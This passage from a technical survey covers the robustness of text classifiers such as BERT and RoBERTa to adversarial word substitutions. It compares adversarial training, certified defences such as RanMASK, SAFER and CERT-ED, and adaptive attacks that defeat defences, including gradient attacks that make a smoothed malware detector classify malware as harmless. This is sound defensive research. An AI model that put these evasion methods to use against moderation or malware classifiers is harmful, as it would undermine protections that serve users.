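|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4.1–10.2× | 1 | +0.2 / +1.1 | No |
| FreeLB | 2.2–3.1× | 1 | +0.2 / +0.9 | No |
| TAVAT | 2.6–4.2× | 1 | +0.3 / +0.9 | No |
| FreeLB++ | – | 1 | +0.6 / +1.1 | No |
| ASCC | – | 1 | −2.2 / −4.3 | Yes |
| DNE | – | 100 / 16 | −0.6 / −1.7 | Yes |
| SAFER | – | 100 / 16 | −0.2 / −0.6 | Yes |
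| RanMASK | – | 100 / 16 | −2.8 / +0.2 | No |
| RSMI | 1.9× | 5 or more | −0.1 / −2.4 | No |
| DiffuseDef on FreeLB++ | – | about 5 | +0.4 / +1.1 | No |
| AdvFooler | None | 1 | −0.5 / −0.2 | No |
| DDM | 1.1× | 1 | 0.0 / +0.5 | No |
| Label smoothing | 1.1× | 1 | +0.2 / +1.0 | No |
| TTSO | 1.0–1.1× | 1 | +0.2 / +0.5 | No |

Wang and Lin measured the times for PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT, label smoothing and TTSO with RoBERTa on three datasets. The times for RSMI and DDM come from their developers. The figure for DiffuseDef is an estimate. DiffuseDef runs one extra layer five times on each of ten copies, and these 50 passes take about as much computation as four passes through BERT's 12 layers.

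The three methods that need a synonym list all lost clean accuracy on both datasets, while adversarial training on embeddings lost none. On AG News, the sampling error for 7,600 test texts is about 0.7 points. RanMASK's drop of 2.8 points is well above that, but FreeLB++'s rise of 0.6 points is within it.

Adversarial training adds computation once, during training, while randomised smoothing adds it every time the model classifies a text. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, training with 30-step FreeLB++ for four epochs on AG News's 120,000 texts needs the equivalent of about 42 million more forward passes than ordinary training. SAFER with 100 copies needs 99 extra forward passes per prediction, so its extra computation would match that of FreeLB++ after about 420,000 texts. A service that moderates millions of posts would reach that number quickly, but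 one that screens a few hundred documents a day might take years.

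## Guarantees that cover every allowed substitution

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst substitutions that a search finds, so a better search may still find worse ones. A certificate bounds the effect of every allowed substitution. The two main ways to get one for text are interval bound propagation, which follows the range of possible values through the network, and randomised smoothing, which counts how many of the altered copies an attacker can affect.

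### A box around each word's synonyms

Jia and colleagues replace each word by the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all its allowed substitutes. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the embedding of word $w$, the box at position $i$ runs from

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j \quad \text{to} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

The embeddings used earlier were "clever" (1, 1), "smart" (3, 1) and "witty" (2, 3), so the box that encloses them spans 1 to 3 in each dimension. The box also contains points such as (1, 3), which are not the embedding of any word.

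Now send the box through a linear layer with two units,

$$z_1 = e_1 - e_2, \qquad z_2 = -e_1 + 2e_2 + 1,$$

followed by a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. To find the lowest possible $z_1$, take the lowest $e_1$ and the highest $e_2$, because $e_2$ has a negative weight. This gives 1 − 3 = −2, and the highest value is 3 − 1 = 2. For $z_2$, the same rule gives −3 + 2 + 1 = 0 and −1 + 6 + 1 = 6. The ReLU then raises the lower end of the first interval to 0. Suppose the margin between "positive" and "negative" is the sum of the two units minus 1.

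| Input | First unit after ReLU | Second unit after ReLU | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| smart | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| witty | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Box | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 | −1 to 7 |

All three words give a positive margin, so the classifier is robust here, but the box is not enough to prove it. The lowest margin in the box, −1, occurs only when both units are zero, and none of the words makes both zero. If the last step added 0.5 instead of subtracting 1, the lowest margin would be 0.5 and the certificate would succeed.

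A real text has one box per position, and a single pass carries all the boxes through the network, so the result covers every combination of substitutions. With more than two labels, the guarantee requires the correct label's lowest score to exceed the highest score of every other label. Jia and colleagues certified 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

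### Training for the certificate

The bounds are useless on an ordinary network, so Jia and colleagues train the network to make them tight. They minimise

$$(1-\kappa)\,L + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}},$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the highest loss the boxes allow and $\kappa$ sets the balance. The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start cost five points of certified accuracy. The network also learns to transform the word embeddings before the boxes are drawn, so that synonyms fit into small boxes. Without that step, no convolutional network got above 52.2%.

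The next table shows accuracy under the genetic attack and certified accuracy. An attacker may change every word, with up to eight substitutes for each. On SNLI, the attacker may change only the second sentence.

| Dataset and network | Normal training: attack | Normal training: certified | Training with boxes: attack | Training with boxes: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | 9.6% | 0.8% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
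| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% | 0.1% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | 40.5% | 2.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% | 1.4% | 73.7% | 72.4% |

Training for these guarantees lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the word-vector network on SNLI. The IMDB network reached only 86% on its own training texts, and making it deeper or wider didn't help. An epoch took two to four times as long as in normal training.

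When the genetic attack still succeeded against the certified network, it usually changed only a couple of words, and the network's confidence in its answer had mostly been low before the attack. Errors that required changing many words almost disappeared.

### Why the boxes grow in a transformer

These are small networks. In a linear layer, the width of an output interval is the sum of the input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. The bound ignores the signs of the weights, so changes that would cancel in the actual network add up in the bound. If every layer doubled the widths, 12 layers would multiply them by 4,096. Jia and colleagues suspect that this kind of build-up explains the weaker LSTM results, since an LSTM applies one step per word.

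Attention loosens the bounds further. If two words have attention scores that can each lie between −1 and 1, each attention weight can range from 12% to 88%. The next step's bounds must include the case where both weights are 88%, even though real weights add up to 100%. Each score is also a product of two uncertain vectors, and attention spreads the uncertainty about one word to every other position.

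BERT's word pieces are a further obstacle because the method needs one embedding per word, and a substitute may split into a different number of pieces, shifting everything after it. Researchers have built interval-style bounds for transformers, but *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports that they work only for models with few, small layers.

### Counting the copies an attacker can reach

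Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because its certificate never looks inside the network. Take RanMASK, which hides most of the words in each copy and lets the copies vote. Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy shows $k$ of them, and an attacker changes $d$ words. Pair each copy of the original text with the copy of the altered text that hides the same positions. If all the changed words are hidden, the two copies are identical and must get the same label. Only copies that show at least one changed word can vote differently, and their share is

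$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}.$$

The correct label's vote share $v_y$ can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$. If $v_y - \Delta > 0.5$, the correct label keeps its majority whatever the new words are.

With 40 words and 90% masking, each copy shows four words. If the attacker changes two words, the chance that a copy shows neither is 36/40 × 35/39, or 80.8%, so $\Delta$ is 19.2%. If the classifier labels 75% of a text's copies correctly before the attack, it will label at least 55.8% correctly afterward, which is still a majority, so the text is certified. If it starts at 65%, the share could fall to 45.8%, so the text is not certified.

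| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word | Vote share needed | Needed with RanMASK's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% | 61.9% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 55.2% | impossible | impossible |

The masking has to be heavy because, if only 50% of the words are masked, a single changed word appears in half of the copies and could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie.

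The last column comes from a refinement by Zeng and colleagues. A copy that already voted for the wrong label can't be lost, so the possible loss is only $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the share of correct votes among the copies that show a changed word. Zeng and colleagues set $\beta$ equal to the overall vote share because the two nearly matched for randomly chosen words, but an attacker picks the words and so determines $\beta$. In the example with 65% of the vote, this estimate gives a worst case of 52.5%, which is enough to certify two substitutions. If the attacker picks two words whose copies all voted correctly, the true worst case is 45.8%. Without more knowledge of the network, only $\beta = 1$ gives a guarantee.

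The published counts also seem to be one word too high. The paper's procedure raises $d$ until the condition fails, then returns that failing value. With 40% masking, one changed word appears in about 60% of the copies, so no text can meet the condition for even one changed word, yet the paper lists a median of one certified word. *MaskPure*, which uses a similar procedure, lists one word even at 10% masking.

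Zeng and colleagues report that over half of AG News texts are certified for any five changed words at 90% masking. The correct number is probably four, even before correcting $\beta$. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) reran RanMASK on AG News and found that the median text was certified for two changed words at 80% masking and four at 95%, each one word fewer than in the original paper. On SST-2, the published median is two words at 80% masking, where clean accuracy is 81.4%, compared with 92.4% at 30% masking.

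The certificate is also statistical, because there are too many possible copies to classify them all. Zeng and colleagues estimate the vote share from 5,000 copies and use a lower limit that holds with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, not to the vote over the smaller sample that a service draws for each text.

### What SAFER assumes about synonyms

SAFER replaces words with related words instead of masking them, so its certificate depends on how much the replacement lists overlap. For each word, Ye and colleagues find the synonym whose list has the smallest overlap with the word's own list. Call that overlap $q_i$. If the attacker may change every word, any label's vote share can move by at most

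$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i,$$

and the certificate holds if the correct label leads the runner-up by more than $2q_X$. The factor of two is there because the runner-up can gain what the correct label loses.

With two replaceable words whose overlaps are 80%, $q_X$ is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the lead must exceed 72 points. With four such words, $q_X$ is 0.59 and no lead is large enough. Long reviews can still pass because many words don't reduce the product. If a word and everything linked to it through chains of synonyms form a group of at most 100 words, all words in the group get the same list, so swapping one for another leaves the mix of copies unchanged.

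SAFER, a method from Ye and colleagues, certified 87.4% of IMDB reviews using BERT, with no limit on the number of changed words. Using a convolutional network, it certified 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for interval bounds on the same synonym lists. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% and interval bounds 14.0%.

On IMDB, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was highest with the default of 100 words per list. It fell to 65.6% with 20 words, because shorter lists overlap less, and to 65.1% with 1,000 words, because the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the extra overlap.

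The proof assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym table and that the table is the same for every text. If the table lists one word as a synonym of another, it must also list the second as a synonym of the first, and both words must have replacement lists of the same length.

### Insertion, deletion and reordering

Even within its own terms, a substitution certificate says nothing about an attacker who adds a word. Text-CRS treats each kind of edit as a change in the order of the words, a change in their embeddings, or both, and uses a different kind of noise for each:

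| Edit | Random change used for smoothing |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Noise that favours close synonyms over distant ones |
| Reordering | Random reordering of positions |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on the embeddings |
| Deletion | Each embedding kept or set to zero at random |

For plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard result guarantees the label for any shift of the embeddings shorter than

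$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$ and votes of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 1.28.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% for Text-CRS across five attacks, using LSTM and BERT classifiers on AG News, Amazon and IMDB. The certificates limit the attacker by distance between embeddings, so they don't guarantee the label against changes to any two words. The CERT-ED paper argues that for texts of more than two words, Text-CRS does not guarantee the label against even one arbitrary edit.

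*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) covers all insertions, deletions and substitutions using only random deletion. Each copy of the text loses each item of the sequence with probability $p$. If an attacker inserts a word and a copy loses it, that copy could also have come from the original text. Masking wouldn't achieve this, since the inserted word would leave an extra mask symbol.

For $d$ substitutions, a share $p^d$ of the copies lose every changed word. The top label can lose at most $1-p^d$ and the runner-up can gain at most as much, so the label is safe if

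$$p^d \ge 1 - \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the top two vote shares. CERT-ED, which brings the method to text and to more than two labels, proves that the same formula covers any mixture of $d$ edits. With 90% deletion and votes of 90% and 10%, the right side is 0.6. Since 0.9⁴ is 0.66 and 0.9⁵ is 0.59, the certificate covers four edits. A unanimous vote would cover six.

The RS-Del experiments were on malware detection, where the "text" is the bytes of a program. The method reached 91% certified accuracy against any 128 edited bytes. Program files are very long, and a detector can apparently still recognise them with most of their bytes missing.

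### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate wastes some of what a long text could offer. At 90%, a 100-word text keeps about 10 words and a 400-word text about 40, which may be more than the classifier needs. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length:

$$p(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right).$$

$|x|$ is the number of words, and $k$ is chosen so that a text of average length gets the minimum rate $p_{\min}$. If the average is 200 words and $p_{\min}$ is 90%, then $k$ is 20 and a 400-word text loses 95% of its words. At a fixed rate of 95%, a unanimous vote would cover 13 edits, compared with six at 90%. Texts shorter than average stay at 90%, because a lower rate would leave them with little or no certificate.

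The proof is harder than for a fixed deletion rate because inserting a word changes the text's length and therefore the rate, so the original and altered texts produce copies with different probabilities. AdaptDel bounds the effect separately for each possible number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and certifies a number of edits only if every combination of that many edits passes. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group.

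On Yelp, IMDB, spam and unreliable-news texts, the two versions raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50%. Clean accuracy was zero to two points lower than with CERT-ED or RanMASK. In the paper's headline result, the median certificate covers up to $10^{30}$ times as many altered texts, which corresponds to only about five more edits in the CERT-ED results. Each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by more than a million, because any of tens of thousands of words can go in any position.

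### Replacements outside the list

The main objection to certificates based on synonym lists is that BERT-Attack can choose words outside the list. SAFER's 87.4% certified accuracy on IMDB therefore doesn't conflict with its 38.5% accuracy under BERT-Attack in the 2021 benchmark. Ye and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and suggest adding an "unknown word" symbol to every synonym set.

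RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel avoid the objection by counting changed words. Their proofs don't depend on which word the attacker substitutes, so "inordinately" for "highly" counts as one change, as does "fo0lish" for "foolish". An attacker can draw words from BERT or any newer model, and the guarantee holds as long as the number of changed words doesn't exceed the certified number.

That number is small. The next table shows results for RoBERTa classifiers, with 90% deletion for CERT-ED. LUN and SatNews are sets of reliable and unreliable news articles.

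| Dataset | Average words | Clean, ordinary | Clean, CERT-ED | Median certified edits | BERT-Attack, ordinary | BERT-Attack, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 91.7% | 3 | 29.0% | 54.4% |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 9.2% | 55.3% |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 54.6% | 94.7% |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 57.2% | 92.4% |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 5 | 51.3% | 83.3% |

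A median of two means the method certifies about half of the reviews for two edits, which is less than 1% of the words in an average IMDB review. The 2021 benchmark let attackers change 10%, or about 21 words, and the certificate does not cover an attack of that size on a typical review. With 90% deletion, the method can certify at most six edits, so more than half of the spam and LUN texts reach the ceiling. Higher deletion rates can certify more edits. At 95%, the median for spam is ten, and clean accuracy is no lower than at 90%.

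The datasets differ because a spam message contains many signs that it is spam, while a review's verdict can rest on one adjective. A guarantee for any two edits covers changing "good" to "bad", and a classifier that keeps its label after that change misclassifies the new text. So for sentiment, a larger certified number of edits isn't always better. List-based certificates have this problem less because a good list leaves out words with the opposite meaning, but they also exclude many words that a real attacker could use.

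The accuracies under BERT-Attack in the table are well above what the certificates guarantee, but some of that gap may come from a time limit rather than robustness. Huang and colleagues stopped any attack still running after ten minutes and counted the text as having survived. On SatNews, every run of another attack, CLARE, timed out against CERT-ED, so CERT-ED's accuracy under attack equaled its clean accuracy of 93.2%.

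## Testing a defence with attacks built against it

If an attack runs out of time or queries before it fools the classifier on a text, that text counts as a success for the defence, even if some substitution would have worked. Testers design an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence, aiming to remove whatever stopped the ordinary attack.

### Why attacks fail against weak classifiers

Several attacks can fail when a model's scores barely change as words are substituted. Raina and colleagues sharpened DeBERTa's scores with a very low temperature, which does not change the label the model gives to any text. Accuracy on MR still rose under all four attacks they ran.

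| Attack | Ordinary scores | Sharpened scores |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% |

These four attacks get their replacements from a language model, an embedding space, a dictionary and misspellings. But they all use the classifier's scores to choose a replacement, so the same obstacle stopped them all.

Random noise can disrupt even an attack that uses only labels. The label-only attack described earlier stops just before the correct label returns. Near that point, noise can make the classifier mislabel a text it usually gets right, so the attack continues past the point where it should stop. Hoang and colleagues ran this attack on BERT with and without AdvFooler's noise, then classified each finished text five times and took the most common label. Accuracy was 58.3% without noise and 78.8%, 83.3%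 and 85.7% at three increasing noise levels. The attack did not repeat its queries during the search, so an attack that did might find many of the adversarial texts that this one missed.

A search can also try too few combinations of changes. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, added typing errors to sentences from SST-2 and tested RoBERTa on at least 100 versions of each sentence. They put the errors in random places in one test and in the words that most affected the score in the other. At the smallest degree of change, RoBERTa withstood every targeted version for 66.3% of sentences, but every random version for only 35.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the targeted search tried fewer combinations because it repeatedly changed the same few words.

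### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who work on images met this problem earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Huang and colleagues recount in the RS-Del paper that attacks had broken six of them months before the conference. Many of the defences made the network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the images that fooled the network. Some did this with a step that has no useful gradient, some by adding randomness, and some by making the gradient vanish or explode. To attack the defences that used randomness, Athalye and colleagues averaged over many random draws, and Hoang and colleagues later used the same method to test AdvFooler.

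Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested 13 more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and defeated all of them. The developers of those defences had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, which shows that a developer's own adaptive test can miss a weakness that another team finds. The two teams chose which defences to examine, so their 19 failures out of 22 can't be used to estimate how many text defences would fail.

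### What a tester changes

The right change depends on what might be hiding the weakness:

| Possible obstacle | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Votes over altered copies, which barely move | Lets the attack see averaged scores |
| Scores very close to 0% or 100% | Recalibrates the scores, then checks the altered texts on the original classifier |
| New noise on every query | Repeats each query and averages the answers |
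| Misleading scores from any cause | Uses an attack that needs only labels |
| A search that stalls on this classifier | Builds altered texts against another model and transfers them |
| A small budget | Raises the limits until accuracy stops falling |

A defence may pass one of these tests and fail another. With AdvFooler's noise, the average gap between BERT's confidence and its accuracy on AG News was 2.3%, compared with 3.9% without noise. Recalibration would therefore probably have given an attacker little help, but repeating queries did help.

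The tester may also need to change two things together, such as repeating queries and raising the query budget. Hoang and colleagues did this with TextBugger and got a result much like the earlier one for TextFooler. On AG News, repeating queries within the original budget raised AdvFooler's accuracy from 50.1% to 72.2%, but allowing ten times as many queries lowered it to 40.5%. Undefended BERT scored 35.2% under the ordinary attack. On IMDB, AdvFooler's accuracy was 38.6% at the larger budget, compared with 9.2% for undefended BERT.

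### SemRoDe under wider searches

SemRoDe, which trains BERT to represent clean and altered texts similarly, has been tested in more varied ways than most text defences. Formento and colleagues trained it on texts altered by TextFooler, with up to 50 candidate substitutes per word, then varied the number available to the attacker. The table shows accuracy on MR.

| Candidates per word | Ordinary BERT | SemRoDe | Gain |
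|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.8% | 75.2% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 44.6% | 56.2% | 11.6 |
| 10 | 33.8% | 51.8% | 18.0 |
| 50 | 13.8% | 39.4% | 25.6 |
| 100 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 20.6 |
| 150 | 12.0% | 32.6% | 20.6 |

SemRoDe looks best at the customary 50 candidates, out of the six settings. The curve levels off at 100, but the results for 100 and 150 are identical for both classifiers, which suggests that the attack ran out of candidates. The levelling off may therefore reflect the limits of TextFooler's word source more than the limits of word substitution.

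The gain also shrinks when attacks must preserve meaning more closely, as it did for robust attention. When the minimum angular similarity was about 0.96 instead of 0.83, SemRoDe had 70.4% accuracy and ordinary BERT had 62.2%, a gain of 8.2 points.

SemRoDe's training texts all came from a greedy search that ranks the words once and works down the list, so Formento and colleagues then tried other searches that an attacker who knew about SemRoDe might use. Its accuracy fell to 28.2% under beam search and 27.4% under a plain greedy search, which considers every word in each round. Ordinary BERT had 15.6% and 10.2%. SemRoDe's gain over BERT therefore fell from 25.6 points to 12.6 and 17.2, which shows that part of its protection had depended on the attacker's order of search.

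Even these figures may be too high. Their general rules allow $K \times L$ queries, which a plain greedy search can use up in its first round. If the same limit applied here, some searches may have stopped early, which would also explain why beam search did less damage to ordinary BERT than plain greedy search did.

SemRoDe beat ordinary training on the same kind of altered texts by 14.8 points under plain greedy search, but by only 4.6 under beam search. With 500 test texts, the 4.6-point gap is within the sampling error of about five points.

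SemRoDe's robustness also appears to extend beyond word substitutions to changes absent from its training. Its accuracy was 58.8% when the attacker inserted characters, compared with 48.0% for ordinary BERT, and 51.0% when the attacker inserted punctuation, compared with 36.0%.

The gradient-based test is less informative. A HotFlip-style attack with access to the network's weights left SemRoDe with 67.6% accuracy and ordinary BERT with 55.6%. TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy to 13.8% without the weights, so the HotFlip-style attack is too weak to show how well SemRoDe withstands an attacker who has the weights.

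None of these attacks targets the distance penalty. An attack could, for instance, choose replacement words that move a text's final hidden vector toward clean texts with the wrong label. SemRoDe's penalty ignores labels, so it does not discourage this.

Wider searches have also defeated other adversarially trained classifiers. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) report a success rate above 99% overall, and 87% to 100% across five tasks against an adversarially trained RoBERTa. However, human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of the altered texts kept their meaning.

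### A gradient attack on randomised smoothing

RS-Del's developers adapted gradient-based attacks to a smoothed classifier. Their experiments were on malware, but the same method would work on words.

Two features of RS-Del block an ordinary gradient attack. The defence deletes bytes before the network turns them into embeddings, so there is no gradient for the full file. It also classifies by counting votes, and a small change in an embedding usually doesn't change any votes.

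Huang and colleagues removed the first obstacle by computing all the embeddings and then deleting the same positions, which gives the network exactly the same input. They removed the second by averaging probabilities instead of votes. If $E$ contains the embeddings of the whole file and $D_i$ deletes a random selection of them, the attack follows the gradient of

$$\tilde{p}_y(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_y\big(D_i(E)\big).$$

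They used $N = 100$ copies and deleted 97% of the bytes in each. A given byte appears in three copies on average and has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of being missing from all 100. The average therefore gives the attack a direction for almost the whole file.

The next table shows how often each attack made the detector classify malware as harmless. Disp moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file, Slack overwrites unused bytes, and GAMMA adds material from harmless programs. "Transferred" means that the attack ran its search against the undefended detector, and Huang and colleagues then gave the result to RS-Del. Sleipnir2 and VTFeed are collections of programs.

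| Attack | Dataset | Undefended | RS-Del, direct | RS-Del, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, with gradients | Sleipnir2 | 73.8% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| | VTFeed | 94.1% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| Slack, with gradients | Sleipnir2 | 57.9% | 85.3% | 2.9% |
| | VTFeed | 96.0% | 43.9% | 1.0% |
| GAMMA, with scores | Sleipnir2 | 99.2% | 54.1% | 99.6% |
| | VTFeed | 76.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Tests with transferred files alone would have made RS-Del look almost immune to Disp and Slack. A version of Disp that uses scores instead of gradients also failed against RS-Del every time. Once the gradient attack accounted for the deletions, Disp succeeded on more than half of the files in both collections, and on Sleipnir2 Slack fooled RS-Del more often than it fooled the undefended detector.

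GAMMA shows the opposite pattern on Sleipnir2, where the direct attack succeeded on 54.1% of files and the transferred attack on 99.6%. An attacker with direct access could have submitted the transferred files too, so a tester should run both kinds of attack and count a file as safe only if it survives both.

These successes don't contradict RS-Del's certificates, which can cover at most 22 edited bytes with 97% deletion. Disp changed a median of about 17,000 bytes on Sleipnir2. Two attacks that edit only the file header, changing medians of 17 and 58 bytes, never succeeded against RS-Del, but they almost never fooled the undefended detector either.

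### Reporting several kinds and degrees of change

Chen and colleagues argue that a single attack score describes only one kind of weakness. Their toolkit, RobTest, tests eight kinds of change:

- typing errors, lookalike characters and misspellings that sound the same
- synonyms, words that fit the context and changes of word form
- changes of sentence structure and irrelevant additions, such as "True is not False"

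For each kind of change, RobTest varies the degree and reports two scores. The average score is the share of altered versions that the classifier gets right. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the classifier gets every version right. If it gets two of a text's 100 versions wrong, the text counts as 98% right in the average score and as a failure in the worst-case score.

The table shows some of the results for typing errors with RoBERTa on SST-2, where clean accuracy was 95.3%.

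| Degree of change | Random places: average | Random places: worst case | Important words: average | Important words: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| 0.6 | 54.4% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 5.8% |
| Combined score | 82.7% | 21.4% | 63.8% | 49.8% |

The first row also shows that errors cluster in certain sentences. If each random version independently had a 90.1% chance of being labelled correctly, almost no sentence would have all 100 versions labelled correctly, but 35.5% did. A classifier with high average accuracy can therefore still leave many texts easy to attack.

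To combine the degrees, RobTest starts with the score $\theta_1$ at the largest change and works down to the smallest:

$$V_1 = \theta_1, \qquad V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest change gets half of the weight, the next smallest a quarter, and so on. (Chen and colleagues write that a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to heavily altered texts, but the formula does the opposite.)

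They favour small changes because heavily altered texts are less likely to be valid. Their human raters accepted only 25.5% of texts from an attack that used context, 20.0% from one based on synonyms and 31.5% from one based on typing errors. The amount of change predicted the raters' judgements better than sentence similarity, grammar errors or fluency did. The weighting can still let through texts in which one word reverses the verdict, a problem that word budgets share, judging by Dyrmishi and colleagues' results.

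RobTest would suit a comparison of defences because it covers a range of attacks, and a method that helps against synonyms may do nothing for typing errors. Chen and colleagues tested only two sizes of RoBERTa, neither with a defence. The toolkit uses the same searches for every classifier, so it does not adapt its attacks to a defence.

### Which tests each defence has faced

In the next table, "search signal restored" means the tester averaged votes, recalibrated scores, repeated queries or made gradients usable. A defence passes if it keeps more than half its original gain over the undefended classifier. The brackets show how many points of that gain remained. A dash means none of the experiments discussed so far include the test.

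| Defence | Search signal restored | Wider search | Rerun by another team | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | – | – | Passed on AG News and IMDB | – |
| SemRoDe | – | Beam: narrowly failed (13 of 26); plain greedy: passed (17 of 26) | – | – |
| DDi-AT | Failed (1 of 39) | – | – | – |
| High-temperature training | Failed on MR (8 of 38) | – | – | – |
| Label smoothing | – | – | Passed on SST-2 | – |
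| Flooding-X | – | – | Failed on SST-2 (5 of 24) | – |
| AdvFooler | AG News: failed (5 of 15); IMDB: passed (29 of 33) | – | – | – |
| SAFER, with votes | Failed (13 of 60) | – | Passed in three of four tests, without votes | Listed synonyms |
| RanMASK, with votes | Passed at 90% masking (19 of 29), failed at 5% (2 of 50) | – | Passed in four of four tests, without votes | Any few words |
| RSMI | – | – | Passed on AG News and IMDB | – |
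| RS-Del and CERT-ED | Mixed, on malware | – | – | Any few edits |
| Interval bounds | – | – | – | Listed synonyms |
| DiffuseDef, robust attention, growth bounds, DDM | – | – | – | – |

The last row includes some of the highest scores in the earlier comparisons. The obvious test for DiffuseDef is to repeat queries, because its noise changes with every query. FreeLB++ uses no randomness when it makes a prediction, but nobody in these studies recalibrated its scores. PGD, a related method, lost nothing when Raina and colleagues recalibrated its scores.

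### How much each kind of evidence can establish

A single fixed attack can prove that a classifier has a weakness, provided the altered texts are valid. If the attack fails, this shows only that this search, with these settings, did not find an altered text that the classifier mislabels.

Testing a defence against several attacks it was not trained on supports a broader claim if the attacks differ in relevant ways. Formento and colleagues measured how many replacements two word sources share, as a percentage of all the replacements either offers for a word. TextFooler's embeddings shared an average of 1.6% with WordNet, 3.6% with BERT's suggestions and 10.4% with GloVe embeddings. SemRoDe's gains under attacks that use these four sources are therefore good evidence that it has learned more than a single word list. But all four attacks are guided by the classifier's scores, and Raina and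 colleagues' sharpened classifier also did better under four attacks without being any more robust.

Testing a defence with an adaptive attack at increasing budgets supports a claim about attackers who understand the defence, up to the largest budget tried. The curve of results against budget should level off, and the tester should check that it didn't do so only because the attack ran out of candidates. The adaptive attack should also do at least as much damage to the undefended classifier as an ordinary attack does.

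Independent replication guards against a developer's mistakes and choice of favourable settings. Hoang and colleagues' results provide a partial check on the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, because the two studies tested five of the same defences under similar limits. The table shows each defence's gain over undefended BERT in percentage points, with the 2021 result first.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
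|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 9.1 / 4.4 | 5.5 / −0.6 | 9.1 / 5.0 | 5.2 / −1.2 |
| FreeLB | 12.5 / 13.1 | 16.7 / 5.5 | 19.1 / 17.0 | 15.9 / 12.9 |
| InfoBERT | 12.7 / 10.7 | 15.2 / 9.5 | 8.9 / 13.4 | 5.5 / 12.0 |
| SAFER | 12.7 / 9.9 | 12.1 / 4.9 | 29.2 / 38.6 | 32.7 / 34.2 |
| RanMASK | 18.8 / 17.8 | 22.3 / 14.6 | 11.7 / 23.9 | 30.2 / 24.2 |

Among these five, RanMASK gained the most on AG News and SAFER the most on IMDB, in both studies and under both attacks. The sizes of the gains were less stable, and under BERT-Attack on AG News all five gains were 6 to 11 points smaller in the later study. Both teams used fixed attacks, so their agreement makes the measurements more credible but doesn't rule out a weakness that both attacks miss. The strongest replication would be for a second team to build its own adaptive attack, as Tramèr and colleagues did for images.

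Of the evidence here, only a certificate also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, because it does not depend on how the attacker searches. For texts without a certificate, the classifier's robustness still has to be tested with attacks.
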